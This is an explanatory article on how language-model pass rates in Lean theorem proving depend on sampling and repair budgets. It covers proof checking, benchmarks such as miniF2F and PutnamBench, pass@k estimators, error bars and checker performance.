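# Sampling, checking and repairing formal proofs: how budgets change the pass rates reported for language models

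## How a model's formal proof is written, checked and repaired

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. The program that checks the proof is called a proof assistant. Lean, Isabelle and Coq (now Rocq) are the best known, and most recent work on language models uses Lean. Researchers usually test a model on a fixed set of theorems and report a pass rate, which is the share of theorems for which the proof assistant accepted at least one of the model's proofs.

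In most evaluations, a model writes several candidate proofs per theorem, and in many it also sees the error messages and revises the proofs that failed. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that their larger model proves 88.1% of the theorems in a standard test set when it may write 32 proofs per theorem. The same model proves more than 92% when it may write several thousand, or revise each of the 32 up to five times. Interpreting such pass rates requires knowing how many attempts and revisions the evaluators allowed, and understanding those limits requires some idea of what a formal proof is.

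### Lean, tactics and the kernel

A formal statement is a theorem in the proof assistant's own language. In Lean, the fact that the order of addition does not matter for natural numbers looks like this:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers a and b, and states the equation to prove. The proof goes after `by`, replacing the placeholder `sorry`.

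Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as a term of that type. A term is an expression in Lean's underlying logic that other software can check independently. Proof terms quickly become long and awkward to write by hand, so people and language models mostly write tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, describes tactics as programs that modify a proof state. The proof state is an ordered list of goals, each consisting of the available assumptions and a claim still to prove. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more subgoals. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

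*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof that GPT-4 found. The theorem states that for all integers a and b of at least 2 there are positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. The proof names the variables with the tactic `intro` and then supplies the values a − 1, b − 1 and 1 with `use`. Choosing these values is the only mathematical idea in the proof. Lean's automation proves the remaining three inequalities with `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, and the remaining equation with `ring`, which rearranges algebraic expressions.

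Tactics can be elaborate programs with bugs, so Lean checks every finished proof term with its kernel, a small component that does nothing else. Because every tactic has to produce such a term, a faulty tactic does not endanger the soundness of the whole system, according to the Lean reference manual; at worst the user gets a confusing error. This makes Lean attractive for testing language models, because an evaluator can score proofs from an unreliable model without reading them, provided that the formal statement is right and the evaluation closes a few loopholes.

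Most proofs also import Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, which supplies definitions and thousands of named theorems that a proof can cite. Citing them correctly is hard. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, found that the largest sources of error in their system's proofs were Mathlib theorems and tactics that the model had misidentified or misused. Names also change between versions of the library.

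The placeholder `sorry` is a tactic that closes any goal without proving it, and the Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* recommends it for standing in for unfinished parts of a proof. Lean gives a warning rather than an error when it is used, so a test that checks only for errors would count a proof by `sorry` as a success. Internally, `sorry` becomes an axiom named `sorryAx`, which appears when the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs recommends this command for finding incomplete proofs. Evaluators therefore reject candidates that contain `sorry`, even though the problem files normally use the same word to mark where the model's proof should go.

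### The loop and its settings

The harness is the code around the model in an evaluation: its prompts, tools, limits and scoring rule. It passes each candidate proof to the checker, which consists of Lean, the library and any extra tests, such as the one for `sorry`. With repair switched on, a typical harness runs like this:

```
settings: N chains, R repair rounds, token limit L, time limit S

for i = 1 to N:
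    candidate = model(theorem)                  # within L tokens
    for r = 0 to R:
        verdict, diagnostic = check(candidate)  # within S seconds
        if verdict = accepted:
            return SOLVED                       # stopping rule
        if r < R:
            candidate = model(theorem, candidate, diagnostic)
return NOT SOLVED
```

The diagnostic is the error message that the checker returns for a rejected proof. A repair round is one further call to the model that includes the rejected proof, its diagnostic or both. A chain is a first candidate and all the repairs that follow from it. N is the sample budget and R is the repair budget.

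A chain with up to R repair rounds needs at most 1 + R checks, so N chains need at most N(1 + R) checks per theorem and the same number of model calls. With R = 0, the loop is plain repeated sampling. Lin and colleagues used 32 chains and two repair rounds in their standard test with repair, or up to 96 checks per theorem, compared with 32 without repair.

The token limit caps how much the model may write, including any reasoning before the proof. A token is a word or part of a word. In the same test, the first candidate could use up to 30,000 tokens, and the total limit in repair mode was 40,000. A first attempt that used all 30,000 would leave only 10,000 for both repairs, so the two rounds would help less on hard theorems, where models tend to write more. The time limit keeps a slow candidate from occupying the checker indefinitely.

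Chains are independent, so a laboratory with enough hardware can run them all at once, but each repair round in a chain has to wait for the verdict on the previous attempt. Two settings with the same number of checks can therefore take very different amounts of time, depending on how they divide the checks between chains and rounds.

Stopping at the first accepted proof saves money if the only question is whether the model can prove the theorem within its budget. Some evaluators continue sampling after that. In *MiniF2F*, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) ran more attempts than their score required and averaged over them, which gives a steadier estimate of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds.

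### A proof that fails and its repair

Take the theorem about a + b again, with one chain and one repair round. Suppose that the model's first candidate is a single tactic:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  rfl
```

`rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves an equation whose two sides are equal by definition, meaning that Lean can reduce both to the same expression by unfolding definitions and computing. Course notes from Imperial College London give 2 + 2 = 4 as an example: for natural numbers, both sides unfold to the fourth successor of zero. Here the tactic fails. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so that n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. When the second number is an unknown b, neither rule applies and the computation gets stuck. The commutativity of addition needs a proof by induction; as a Lean tutorial from Lovett Software remarks,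 it is certainly not true by definition. Lean rejects the candidate with a diagnostic of this kind:

```
tactic 'rfl' failed, the left-hand side
  a + b
is not definitionally equal to the right-hand side
  b + a
a b : Nat
⊢ a + b = b + a
```

The wording follows a message about a similar equation that mars0i (2024), in *Confusion about use of "definitional equality" in FPIL*, posted on the Lean community's forum; other versions of Lean may phrase it differently. The last two lines are the proof state, with the claim still to prove after the symbol ⊢. The harness now assembles a repair prompt, which in outline contains:

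```
Theorem:        add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a
Failed proof:   rfl
Error message:  a + b is not definitionally equal to b + a
Proof state:    a b : Nat  ⊢  a + b = b + a
Instruction:    return a corrected proof
```

The model returns a new candidate:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

`Nat.add_comm` is Lean's name for the theorem that addition of natural numbers commutes, and `exact` supplies it, applied to a and b, as the finished proof term. The kernel accepts it, and the chain ends after two checks, the maximum for these settings. If the model had written `Nat.add_comm b a` instead, Lean would have rejected the repair, because that term proves b + a = a + b. A second round would probably have corrected this trivial slip, but with R = 1 the theorem counts as unsolved.

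Real repair prompts contain much the same information. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, give the model the error message, the local proof state and the failing proof. Lin and colleagues also keep the model's reasoning from the earlier attempt. This material accumulates over a long chain of repairs, so the harness's designers have to decide how much of it to keep. Requena and colleagues compared prompts containing only the last attempt, the last five attempts, or a short page of notes that the model rewrites after each failure.

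A diagnostic can mislead because it marks where Lean got stuck, which may not be where the mistake is. Wang and colleagues produced about 260,000 broken proofs by making small changes to correct ones, and they note that when they swapped one theorem for a similar one, the error could appear far from the swap. The larger model of Lin and colleagues repaired 26.8% of 1,835 such proofs, with a single try at each. A model with 4 billion parameters, about an eighth of the size, went from 1.1% to 27.4% after training on examples of this kind. Planted errors differ from the errors a prover makes by itself, so these rates are weak evidence of how often repair succeeds within a full loop. They do suggest that using a diagnostic is a separate skill that models can learn.

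Instead of repairing a failed proof, the model can make a fresh retry, writing a new candidate from the theorem alone. In the example, a fresh retry might produce `rfl` again, or it might produce `Nat.add_comm a b`. On a harder theorem, the repair prompt carries the old plan along with the error message, which helps if the plan was nearly right, but a fresh retry may be better if the plan was hopeless. Either option uses one model call and one check, although the repair prompt is longer, so the gain from repair has to be measured against the same number of fresh retries.

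### miniF2F and PutnamBench

Most published results come from two collections of problems. One is miniF2F, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2021. It contains 488 formal statements of school and Olympiad mathematics problems, split evenly between validation and testing. They come from the American contests AMC and AIME, the International Mathematical Olympiad, the MATH collection of exercises, and custom problems of similar difficulty.

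Tsoukalas and colleagues based PutnamBench on the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, the leading mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. The benchmark began in 2024 with 640 theorems, and the University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* website now lists 672 in Lean.

Both benchmarks have changed over time. Lin and colleagues counted 644 problems in PutnamBench, while *Ax-Prover* (2025), a paper on another Lean prover, counted 660, so a percentage on PutnamBench means little without the total number of problems. In miniF2F, the number of problems has stayed the same but the statements have changed. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the formal statements with the English problems, found discrepancies in more than half of them, and published a corrected version, miniF2F-v2. Lin and colleagues used a different version,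 in which the makers of another prover, Kimina, had fixed some incorrect statements. A careless formalization may be easier to prove than the original problem, or it may be false, in which case no budget will produce a proof. Lean cannot catch these errors because it checks only that a statement has a proof, not that the statement matches the intended problem.

miniF2F and PutnamBench also differ in how they handle problems that ask for an answer, such as "find all functions with this property". miniF2F writes the answer into the theorem, so the model only has to prove it. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer, and PutnamBench keeps the answer separate from the theorem so that evaluators can either supply it or require the model to find it. Finding the answer can be most of the difficulty, so readers need to know which option the evaluators chose.

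### Step-by-step search, whole proofs and the arrival of repair

The loop above uses whole-proof generation, in which the model writes a complete proof and the checker accepts or rejects it as a whole. Most earlier systems searched step by step. The model received the current proof state and proposed a few tactics, Lean ran them, and a search algorithm chose which of the resulting states to extend. An "attempt" in such a system is a whole search. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-f, a language model for theorem proving, on the Lean version of miniF2F, each search could expand 128 states and try 16 tactics at each. GPT-f's pass@1 of 24.6% therefore reflects searches of up to 2,048 tactics per theorem, whereas pass@1 for a whole-proof model is based on one generated proof per theorem.

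First and Ringer (2023) introduced whole-proof repair in *Baldur*. They fine-tuned Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematics, to write complete proofs for Isabelle. For repair, they trained a second model to produce the human proof from the theorem, a failed proof and Isabelle's error message. On 6,336 test theorems, 16 plain samples per theorem proved 34.8%, and eight samples with one repair each proved 36.3%. The gain of 1.5 percentage points is modest, but it comes at a matched budget, meaning that both methods were allowed the same number of model calls, here 16 per theorem. A repair model trained without the error messages did no better than plain sampling at the same budget, which suggests that the improvement came from the error message rather than from seeing the failed proof. Repair also did slightly better in a small test of longer chains, where one proof followed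 by two repairs solved 26.2% of the theorems and three plain samples solved 25.4%.

*An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving* (Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2023) brought error messages into step-by-step search without training a model. Its system, COPRA, prompted GPT-4 for the next tactic and ran it. If the tactic failed, the next prompt included the error message and a list of tactics that had already failed in that state. COPRA also discarded tactics that ran without error but left the goals no easier, and it backtracked to an earlier state after a few unsuccessful queries. With at most 60 queries per theorem, it proved 26.63% of the miniF2F test problems. When GPT-4 wrote whole proofs instead, it proved 13.52% with one attempt per theorem and 15.98% with 60 independent attempts.

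The comparison with 60 independent proofs equalizes the number of model queries but not the number of tokens. COPRA also had search and bookkeeping as well as error messages, so the result cannot show how much the messages alone contributed. Thakur and colleagues recognized that "attempt" had become too loose a unit, and they reported their results as pass@k-with-n-queries, which gives both the number of attempts and the number of model queries in each. On that measure, ReProver, a prover trained specifically for Lean, reached 25.00% in one attempt with 3,751 queries, slightly below COPRA with 60.

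Repair loops are now common in leading provers. According to Requena and colleagues, whole-proof systems dominate the PutnamBench rankings, and the best of them search Mathlib while revising full proofs in response to Lean's errors. Evaluations of general-purpose models now also allow work over multiple turns. On ProofBench, a set of advanced problems for which Epoch AI tracks results, each model may take up to 40 turns per problem, with library search and code execution.

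When PutnamBench appeared in 2024, GPT-4 solved one of its 640 Lean problems with ten attempts at each. By August 2026, Logical Intelligence's prover had solved all 672 problems (*Aleph prover*, 2026). It called Lean 2,538 times per problem on average, and 37,061 times on the most demanding one. The company first set a limit of $100 per problem, reran the unsolved ones at $300 and then at $1,000, and solved the last few in a further run with another $500 each. The prover also corrected 28 faulty formal statements, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted every correction.

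## What pass@k measures and what repair does to it

Because budgets range from a single attempt per theorem to many thousands, a pass rate means little unless the budget is part of the score, and pass@k is the usual way to include it. Suppose that a model has probability p of producing an accepted proof of some theorem in one attempt, and that its attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for this theorem

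```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its theorems. The probability p depends on the whole evaluation, not just the model. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, point out that changing the resource limit or the scorer changes p even if the model stays the same.

### Estimating pass@k from n samples

Evaluators cannot observe p, so they estimate pass@k from the number of candidates the checker accepts in a finite sample. The simplest method is to generate exactly k candidates per theorem and report the share of theorems with at least one accepted proof. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each theorem contributes a single yes or no.

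Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, wrote more candidates than they needed: 200 per problem, for values of k up to 100. If c of n candidates pass, one can ask how likely it is that k of them, picked at random without replacement, include at least one success. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k candidates out of n, and C(n − c, k) of these contain only failures. The estimator is therefore

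```
1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

With four candidates, one success and k = 2, there are six possible pairs. Three of them contain the success, so the estimate is 50%.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. Chen and colleagues prove this by manipulating binomial coefficients, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) contains a shorter argument. Any k of the n samples, chosen before looking at the results, are k independent attempts, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimator scores each possible choice of k samples as 1 if it contains a success and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. Every score has the same expected value, so their average has it too, even though the choices overlap.

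Substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of pass@k, because it treats the k attempts as draws with replacement from the pool. The same failed candidate can then be drawn repeatedly, whereas k real attempts would each be a new sample. With n = 64, c = 2 and k = 32, this method gives 1 − (62/64)^32, or 63.8%. The unbiased estimator gives 75.4%, because the probability that a random half of the samples contains neither success is (32/64) × (31/63), or 24.6%.

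A single count is not enough to tell which number is better. If p is exactly 2/64, the true pass@32 is 63.8%, and the shortcut is right in this instance. Its bias appears over repeated experiments. About 13% of batches of 64 samples would contain no success, and both formulas give zero for those batches. The unbiased estimator makes up for these zeros by giving a higher value than the shortcut for each count from 1 to 63, so it averages 63.8%, while the shortcut averages only about 55%. The shortcut's error shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory using it could raise its reported pass@32 simply by drawing more samples. Chen and colleagues found that the error did not fully disappear even with n more than five times k.

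Evaluators also have to apply the formula to each theorem separately and then average the results. For k above 1, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that starting from the pooled pass rate generally gives a different quantity. If a model always proves half the theorems and never proves the others, its true pass@32 is 50%, but putting its pooled pass rate of 50% into the formula gives almost 100%.

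An unbiased estimator of pass@k needs at least k samples, as proved in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. The expected value of anything computed from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so when n is less than k it cannot match (1 − p)^k, which has degree k. The number of samples must also be fixed in advance, which is a problem if the harness stops at the first accepted proof. If a prover succeeds on its third attempt, one success in three is a biased estimate of p. For a theorem with p = 50% and no limit on attempts, such fractions average 69%. A run that stops early still shows whether the first success came within k attempts, for each k up to its limit, but it cannot be used to compute the less variable average over subsets.

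### Rankings can reverse with k

Suppose model A always proves the same half of the theorems in a benchmark and never proves the rest, while model B proves each theorem with probability 5% per attempt.

| Attempts per theorem (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 8 | 50% | 33.7% |
| 13 | 50% | 48.7% |
| 14 | 50% | 51.2% |
| 32 | 50% | 80.6% |
| 128 | 50% | 99.9% |

Model A's pass rate is ten times model B's at k = 1 but clearly lower at k = 32. A is the better choice for a single attempt, but B is better for someone with 32 attempts and a checker, because the checker will pick out the one proof that works.

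The same effect occurs in real models, but it is weaker. Evaluators can produce it with a single model by changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which lowers the quality of the typical attempt but raises the chance that at least one of a hundred is right.

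Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate per attempt while barely changing pass@k at larger k. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on about 500 simulated business tasks in five areas. The training raised the success rate per attempt by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the area. The overall difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant at k = 5 and had almost vanished at k = 20. The trained model probably became more consistent on tasks that the original could already solve occasionally.

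Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, found a similar pattern in Lean. They gave another Qwen model four tries at each of 167 difficult miniF2F problems with each of two prompts. One prompt included an earlier failed proof and its diagnostic, and the other only asked for a correct proof. The success rates per try differed by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. Yet the model solved 40 problems with the repair prompt and 45 without it, because the proofs accepted with the repair prompt were concentrated on fewer theorems. A gap of five problems may be chance, but it illustrates how two methods can have about the same pass@1 and different pass@4.

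### The spread of difficulty

The shape of a pass@k curve depends on how p varies across theorems. Consider three provers with the same pass@1 of 50%. The first has p = 50% on every theorem, so its failure rate halves with each attempt and its pass@9 is 99.8%. For the second, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1), so its pass@9 is 90%. The third, model A, stays at 50%.

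At large k, differences in pass@k come mostly from the hardest theorems, because the easier ones are almost certain to be solved. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. Ten attempts would almost certainly solve the first problem and would solve the second 84% of the time. A hundred attempts would still fail to solve the third about 61% of the time.

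This explains a pattern that Brown and colleagues reported in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). As the number of attempts k grew, the negative logarithm of the average pass rate fell roughly as a power law, a·k^(−b). When the pass rate is close to 100%, this logarithm nearly equals the failure rate, so each doubling of k cuts failures by about the same factor. On any single problem, the failure rate should fall much faster, exponentially in k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. Halving the failure rate takes twice as many attempts when b = 1, as in the uniform case above, and about ten times as many when b = 0.3.

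Researchers would like to use this theory to forecast results at budgets too large to run. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes works badly. The points come from the same samples and so are not independent, their errors differ in size, and the line can predict pass rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, and fit it directly to the counts of successes. They also use more of the samples on problems with few successes so far. On sets of problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each, their forecasts came closest to the actual results.

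Singh and Singh object that any such forecast depends on the assumed distribution. A theorem with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.0001 will both nearly always fail all 16 attempts, but their pass@1000 values are 63% and 10%. Adding more theorems does not solve the problem, because the counts from n attempts per theorem generally determine the average pass@k only up to k = n. Singh and Singh used data published by Brown and colleagues to compute the range of failure rates at k = 1000 consistent with the results of 16 attempts per problem. In four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest possible rate was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest.

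One of these benchmarks shows how a forecast can go wrong. It had 127 school mathematics problems, and the model succeeded more than 20% of the time on all but one. On that one it succeeded 13 times in 10,000, so that problem alone accounted for nearly all the failures left at k = 1000. Singh and Singh found that the beta model understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85, compared with smoothed estimates of p. They ask authors to report measured values separately from extrapolated ones, though they do not reject forecasting. Separate reporting seems a reasonable minimum for theorem proving too, where the hardest few theorems often decide a ranking.

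### Repair rounds are not extra samples

Everything so far assumes that attempts on a theorem are independent draws with the same p. Repair gives up this assumption on purpose, because the prompt carries information from the last failure. Let q1 be the probability that the first repair succeeds after the first candidate has failed, and q2 the probability that the second repair succeeds after both earlier candidates have failed. A chain with two repair rounds succeeds with probability

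```
1 − (1 − p)(1 − q1)(1 − q2)
```

If the repair success rates q1 and q2 both equal p, the chain's success rate is pass@3, and repair works exactly as well as fresh retries. With p = 10%, three fresh attempts succeed 27.1% of the time. If each repair succeeds 15% of the time, the chain reaches 35.0%. If each succeeds only 5% of the time, perhaps because the model keeps returning to a plan that can't work, the chain reaches 18.8%, and repairing the failed proof is worse than starting over. Probability theory alone can't determine which case applies.

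Different chains are independent, so an evaluator can run n chains, count the c chains that end in an accepted proof, and use the same estimator to get pass@k for k chains of that length. Pooling the candidates from all chains is a mistake, because the estimator would treat every set of k candidates as a possible run of the prover, including sets that contain a second repair without the proof it repaired. Successful chains also stop early, so the number of candidates depends on the results. Kazdan and colleagues exclude code repair guided by execution feedback from their assumptions, and Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent runs to future work.

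Requena and colleagues clearly distinguish k, the number of independent runs of the prover, from iterations, the revisions within a run. Their comparison of designs, however, plots both on one axis, the number of sampled proofs. The curve for plain sampling shows pass@k, while the curves for systems with repair show pass@1 as the number of iterations grows. This is a sensible way to match the number of candidates, but a reader who takes "pass@1" to mean one proof will greatly underestimate how many were sampled.

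Success rates for separate rounds are also easy to misread. If the earlier prover, for which p takes all values equally often, makes only fresh attempts, its first attempt succeeds on half the theorems, its second on a third of those still unsolved, and its third on a quarter of the remainder. The rate falls because the easier theorems tend to be solved first, not because the prover gets worse. A repair round that fixes 30% of first failures would therefore do slightly worse than a second fresh attempt.

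### Units of budget

How much larger a repair budget is than a plain sampling budget depends on the unit used to count it. The next table compares the standard repair test of Lin and colleagues, which uses 32 chains and two repair rounds, with 32 plain samples. It uses their limits of 30,000 tokens for a first candidate and 40,000 for a whole chain.

| Unit | 32 chains with two repair rounds | 32 plain samples |
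|---|---|---|
| Chains | 32 | 32 |
| Candidates | up to 96 | 32 |
| Tokens written | up to 1.28 million | up to 0.96 million |
| Time, with all chains in parallel | up to three model calls and three checks in sequence | one model call and one check |
| Money | tokens written, repair prompts read, up to 96 checks | tokens written, 32 short prompts read, 32 checks |

The run with repair can accurately be called pass@32, since it has 32 independent chains, but it also submits up to 96 proofs to the checker. The fair baseline therefore depends on what is counted. It is 32 plain samples if we count chains, 96 if we count candidate proofs, and about 43 if we count token limits, because the limit for a chain is only a third higher than for a single sample.

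Chains are the right unit for the estimator. Candidates are a reasonable measure when checking is the bottleneck, but counting them gives a one-line fix the same weight as a long new proof. Tokens better reflect how much computation a given model uses, although a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Seconds matter to a user waiting for an answer, but they depend heavily on the hardware. Dollars allow comparisons between models, but those comparisons only hold until a provider changes its prices.

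Even a token budget is ambiguous, because it may or may not count input, and a repair prompt has to include the history of earlier attempts. In long chains of repairs, Li and Li measured an average of about 9,100 input tokens per attempt on Qwen, compared with 115 for a fresh retry. Repair trailed fresh retries by 25.9 percentage points under a cap of 200,000 input and output tokens combined, but the two were level under a cap of 20,000 output tokens. The test covered only 11 problems, and the model ran without extended reasoning. If a model wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning before each proof, the history would be a smaller share of its total tokens. Olausson and colleagues (2024) also budgeted by tokens when they studied repair of ordinary programs.

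A run can use less than its budget. Sampling stops after one or two candidates on easy theorems but continues to the limit on unsolved ones. A report should therefore give the average number of tokens and checks used, along with the maximum allowed.

### Error bars

On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, one problem is worth 0.41 percentage points, so a lead of half a point amounts to one theorem. When each problem counts as solved or unsolved, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass rate s on M problems as

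```
√( s(1 − s) / M )
```

For a pass rate of s = 90% on M = 244 problems, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 94%. The formula is unreliable near 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a prover that solves all 244 problems, even though a prover with a true pass rate of 98.8% would do so about one time in twenty.

The formula treats the problems as a random draw from a large population of similar ones. Contest problems that someone selected for a benchmark fit this description only loosely. The assumption matters because there are two sources of uncertainty: the choice of problems and the luck of the model's sampling. If each of M problems gets N attempts, the variance of the average success rate is

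```
( variance of p across problems  +  average of p(1 − p) / N ) / M
```

More attempts reduce only the part of the variance that contains N. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and obtained a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points. If a reader cares only about these particular problems, the variance across problems does not count, and enough attempts can make the error as small as desired.

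For pass@k, the sampling part is more complicated. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for a single theorem:

```
variance = Σ w(r) · [ (1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k) ],  r = 1 … k

w(r) = C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)
```

Here w(r) is the probability that two random choices of k samples out of n share r samples. The more the choices overlap, the less averaging over them reduces the noise. For a theorem with p = 1/32 and k = 32, doubling the samples from 32 to 64 lowers the standard deviation of the estimate from 48 points to 30.

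Since p is unknown, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, assumes the worst case, where every problem has the value of p that gives the largest variance. For miniF2F at k = 32, this method gives a 95% margin of 6.3 points with 32 samples per problem and 4.1 with 64. Actual errors should be smaller, because many theorems have p near 0 or 1. The margin doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

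### Paired comparisons

Separate error bars overstate the uncertainty in a comparison of two provers on the same problems. Suppose that prover X solves 222 of the 244 problems and prover Y solves 212, a gap of 4.1 points. Combining their separate standard errors gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the difference, which is too large to rule out chance. Now suppose that both provers solve 210 of the problems, X alone solves 12, Y alone solves 2, and neither solves 20. Using these paired results reduces the standard error of the difference to 1.5 points. Equally good provers would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 only about 1.3% of the time.

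Pairing reduces the variance of the difference in pass rates because the same problems tend to be hard for both provers. Miller shows that the reduction equals twice the covariance of the two provers' success probabilities, divided by the number of problems. A paired test requires the list of problems that each prover solved, so two published percentages are not enough. The test also doesn't correct for unequal budgets. If X had three times as many candidates as Y, the test could show only that X with its larger budget did better than Y with its smaller one.

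Averaging over repeated runs can make a paired comparison more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed millions of answers to individual questions and found that, in paired comparisons, noise from sampling the answers usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions. But more runs can't make up for having very few problems. Li and Li tested 11 problems, with 640 fresh samples per problem and ten repair chains. At 64 attempts, repair scored 18.3 points lower than fresh sampling, but the 95% interval for the difference still ran from −41.8 to +5.3.

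### Proposals to replace pass@k

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose that we stop using pass@k to rank models. They use Bayesian statistics to estimate the average probability of success per attempt, starting from the assumption that every value is equally likely, and report a credible interval. They advise against declaring a winner when two intervals overlap. Under this starting assumption, their method always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy does, so its practical addition is the interval.

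Hariri and colleagues tested the method on 11 models and four sets of competition problems, with 80 attempts per problem. They counted the attempts each measure needed before its ranking settled on the reference ranking. On one set, their method needed about 27 attempts on average and pass@k needed about 49. On two others, the pass@k ranking often did not settle at all.

The test favors their method because the reference ranking was average accuracy over all 80 attempts. Pass@k scored worse partly because it is noisy and partly because it measures something other than average accuracy. In the earlier example, average accuracy ranks model A above model B however many attempts the evaluators collect, but model B is the better choice for a user with 32 attempts and a reliable checker. They also complained that pass@k has no closed-form expression for its variance, but Milletarì and Kundu have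 since supplied one. They recommend reporting pass@1 and pass@k together, each with its uncertainty, along with pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Pass^k matters less for theorem proving, since one accepted proof is enough.

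## Time limits, cached libraries and the speed of checking

A correct proof counts as a failure if Lean does not finish checking it within the time limit. The checker's speed also limits how many candidates an evaluator can test. That speed depends largely on whether the harness reloads Mathlib for every candidate.

### What Lean does during a check

A candidate file usually starts with the line `import Mathlib`, followed by the theorem and its proof. If the harness starts a new Lean process for each candidate, the check goes like this:

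1. Lean finds Mathlib's compiled files on disk and loads them into memory.
2. It parses the rest of the file, one declaration at a time.
3. It elaborates each declaration, which means working out whatever the text leaves implicit and running the tactics to produce a proof term.
4. The kernel checks the term, and Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the collection of definitions and theorems that later declarations can use.

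Loading Mathlib takes about the same time for every candidate proof, because `import Mathlib` loads the whole library even if the proof cites only one theorem. The library has more than 250,000 theorems in over 9,000 files, and loading it takes a few seconds. Everything else takes less than a second for many benchmark proofs, so the import takes up most of their checking time.

This time is separate from the time needed to compile Mathlib. Ullrich (2026), in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*, reports that compiling the library takes nine and a half minutes on a large server with about 23 cores busy, or about 3.6 hours of processor time. Most users never compile it because they can download the compiled files from an online cache. For example, the automated workflow for *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)* (2026), a Lean proof in graph theory,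 retrieves the cache before it builds the project and checks its axioms. Every new Lean process still has to load the downloaded files, so avoiding repeated loading requires a process that keeps running between checks.

### Keeping Mathlib in memory

The Lean REPL (short for read-eval-print loop) is a program that keeps Lean running and takes requests from other software. *Running Lean at Scale*, an engineering article by Harmonic, a company that trains Lean provers, lists its basic operations: running a Lean file and returning the proof states of any unfinished proofs, running a tactic on a saved state, and moving saved states between processes. Once a REPL has loaded Mathlib, later requests can start with it already loaded. Each REPL handles one request at a time, so large projects run many of them. Harmonic ran Lean on nearly 500,000 processors at once while working on International Mathematical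 Olympiad problems.

*Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) manages a pool of REPL processes, one per core. It splits each candidate into a header, which contains only the imports, and a body, which contains the rest. It then looks for an idle process that has already loaded the same header and sends it only the body. When space runs out, the server drops the header that has gone unused the longest. Reusing headers works best when all candidates have the same imports, as they normally do in a benchmark.

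The server checked 9,419 proofs on 64 cores in 7 minutes 56 seconds with this cache and 15 minutes 28 seconds without it. Dos Santos and colleagues report averages of 0.051 and 0.099 seconds per proof, which are so small only because 64 processes ran in parallel. Each proof occupied a core for about 3.2 seconds with the cache and 6.3 seconds without it, so reloading the imports added about three seconds per proof.

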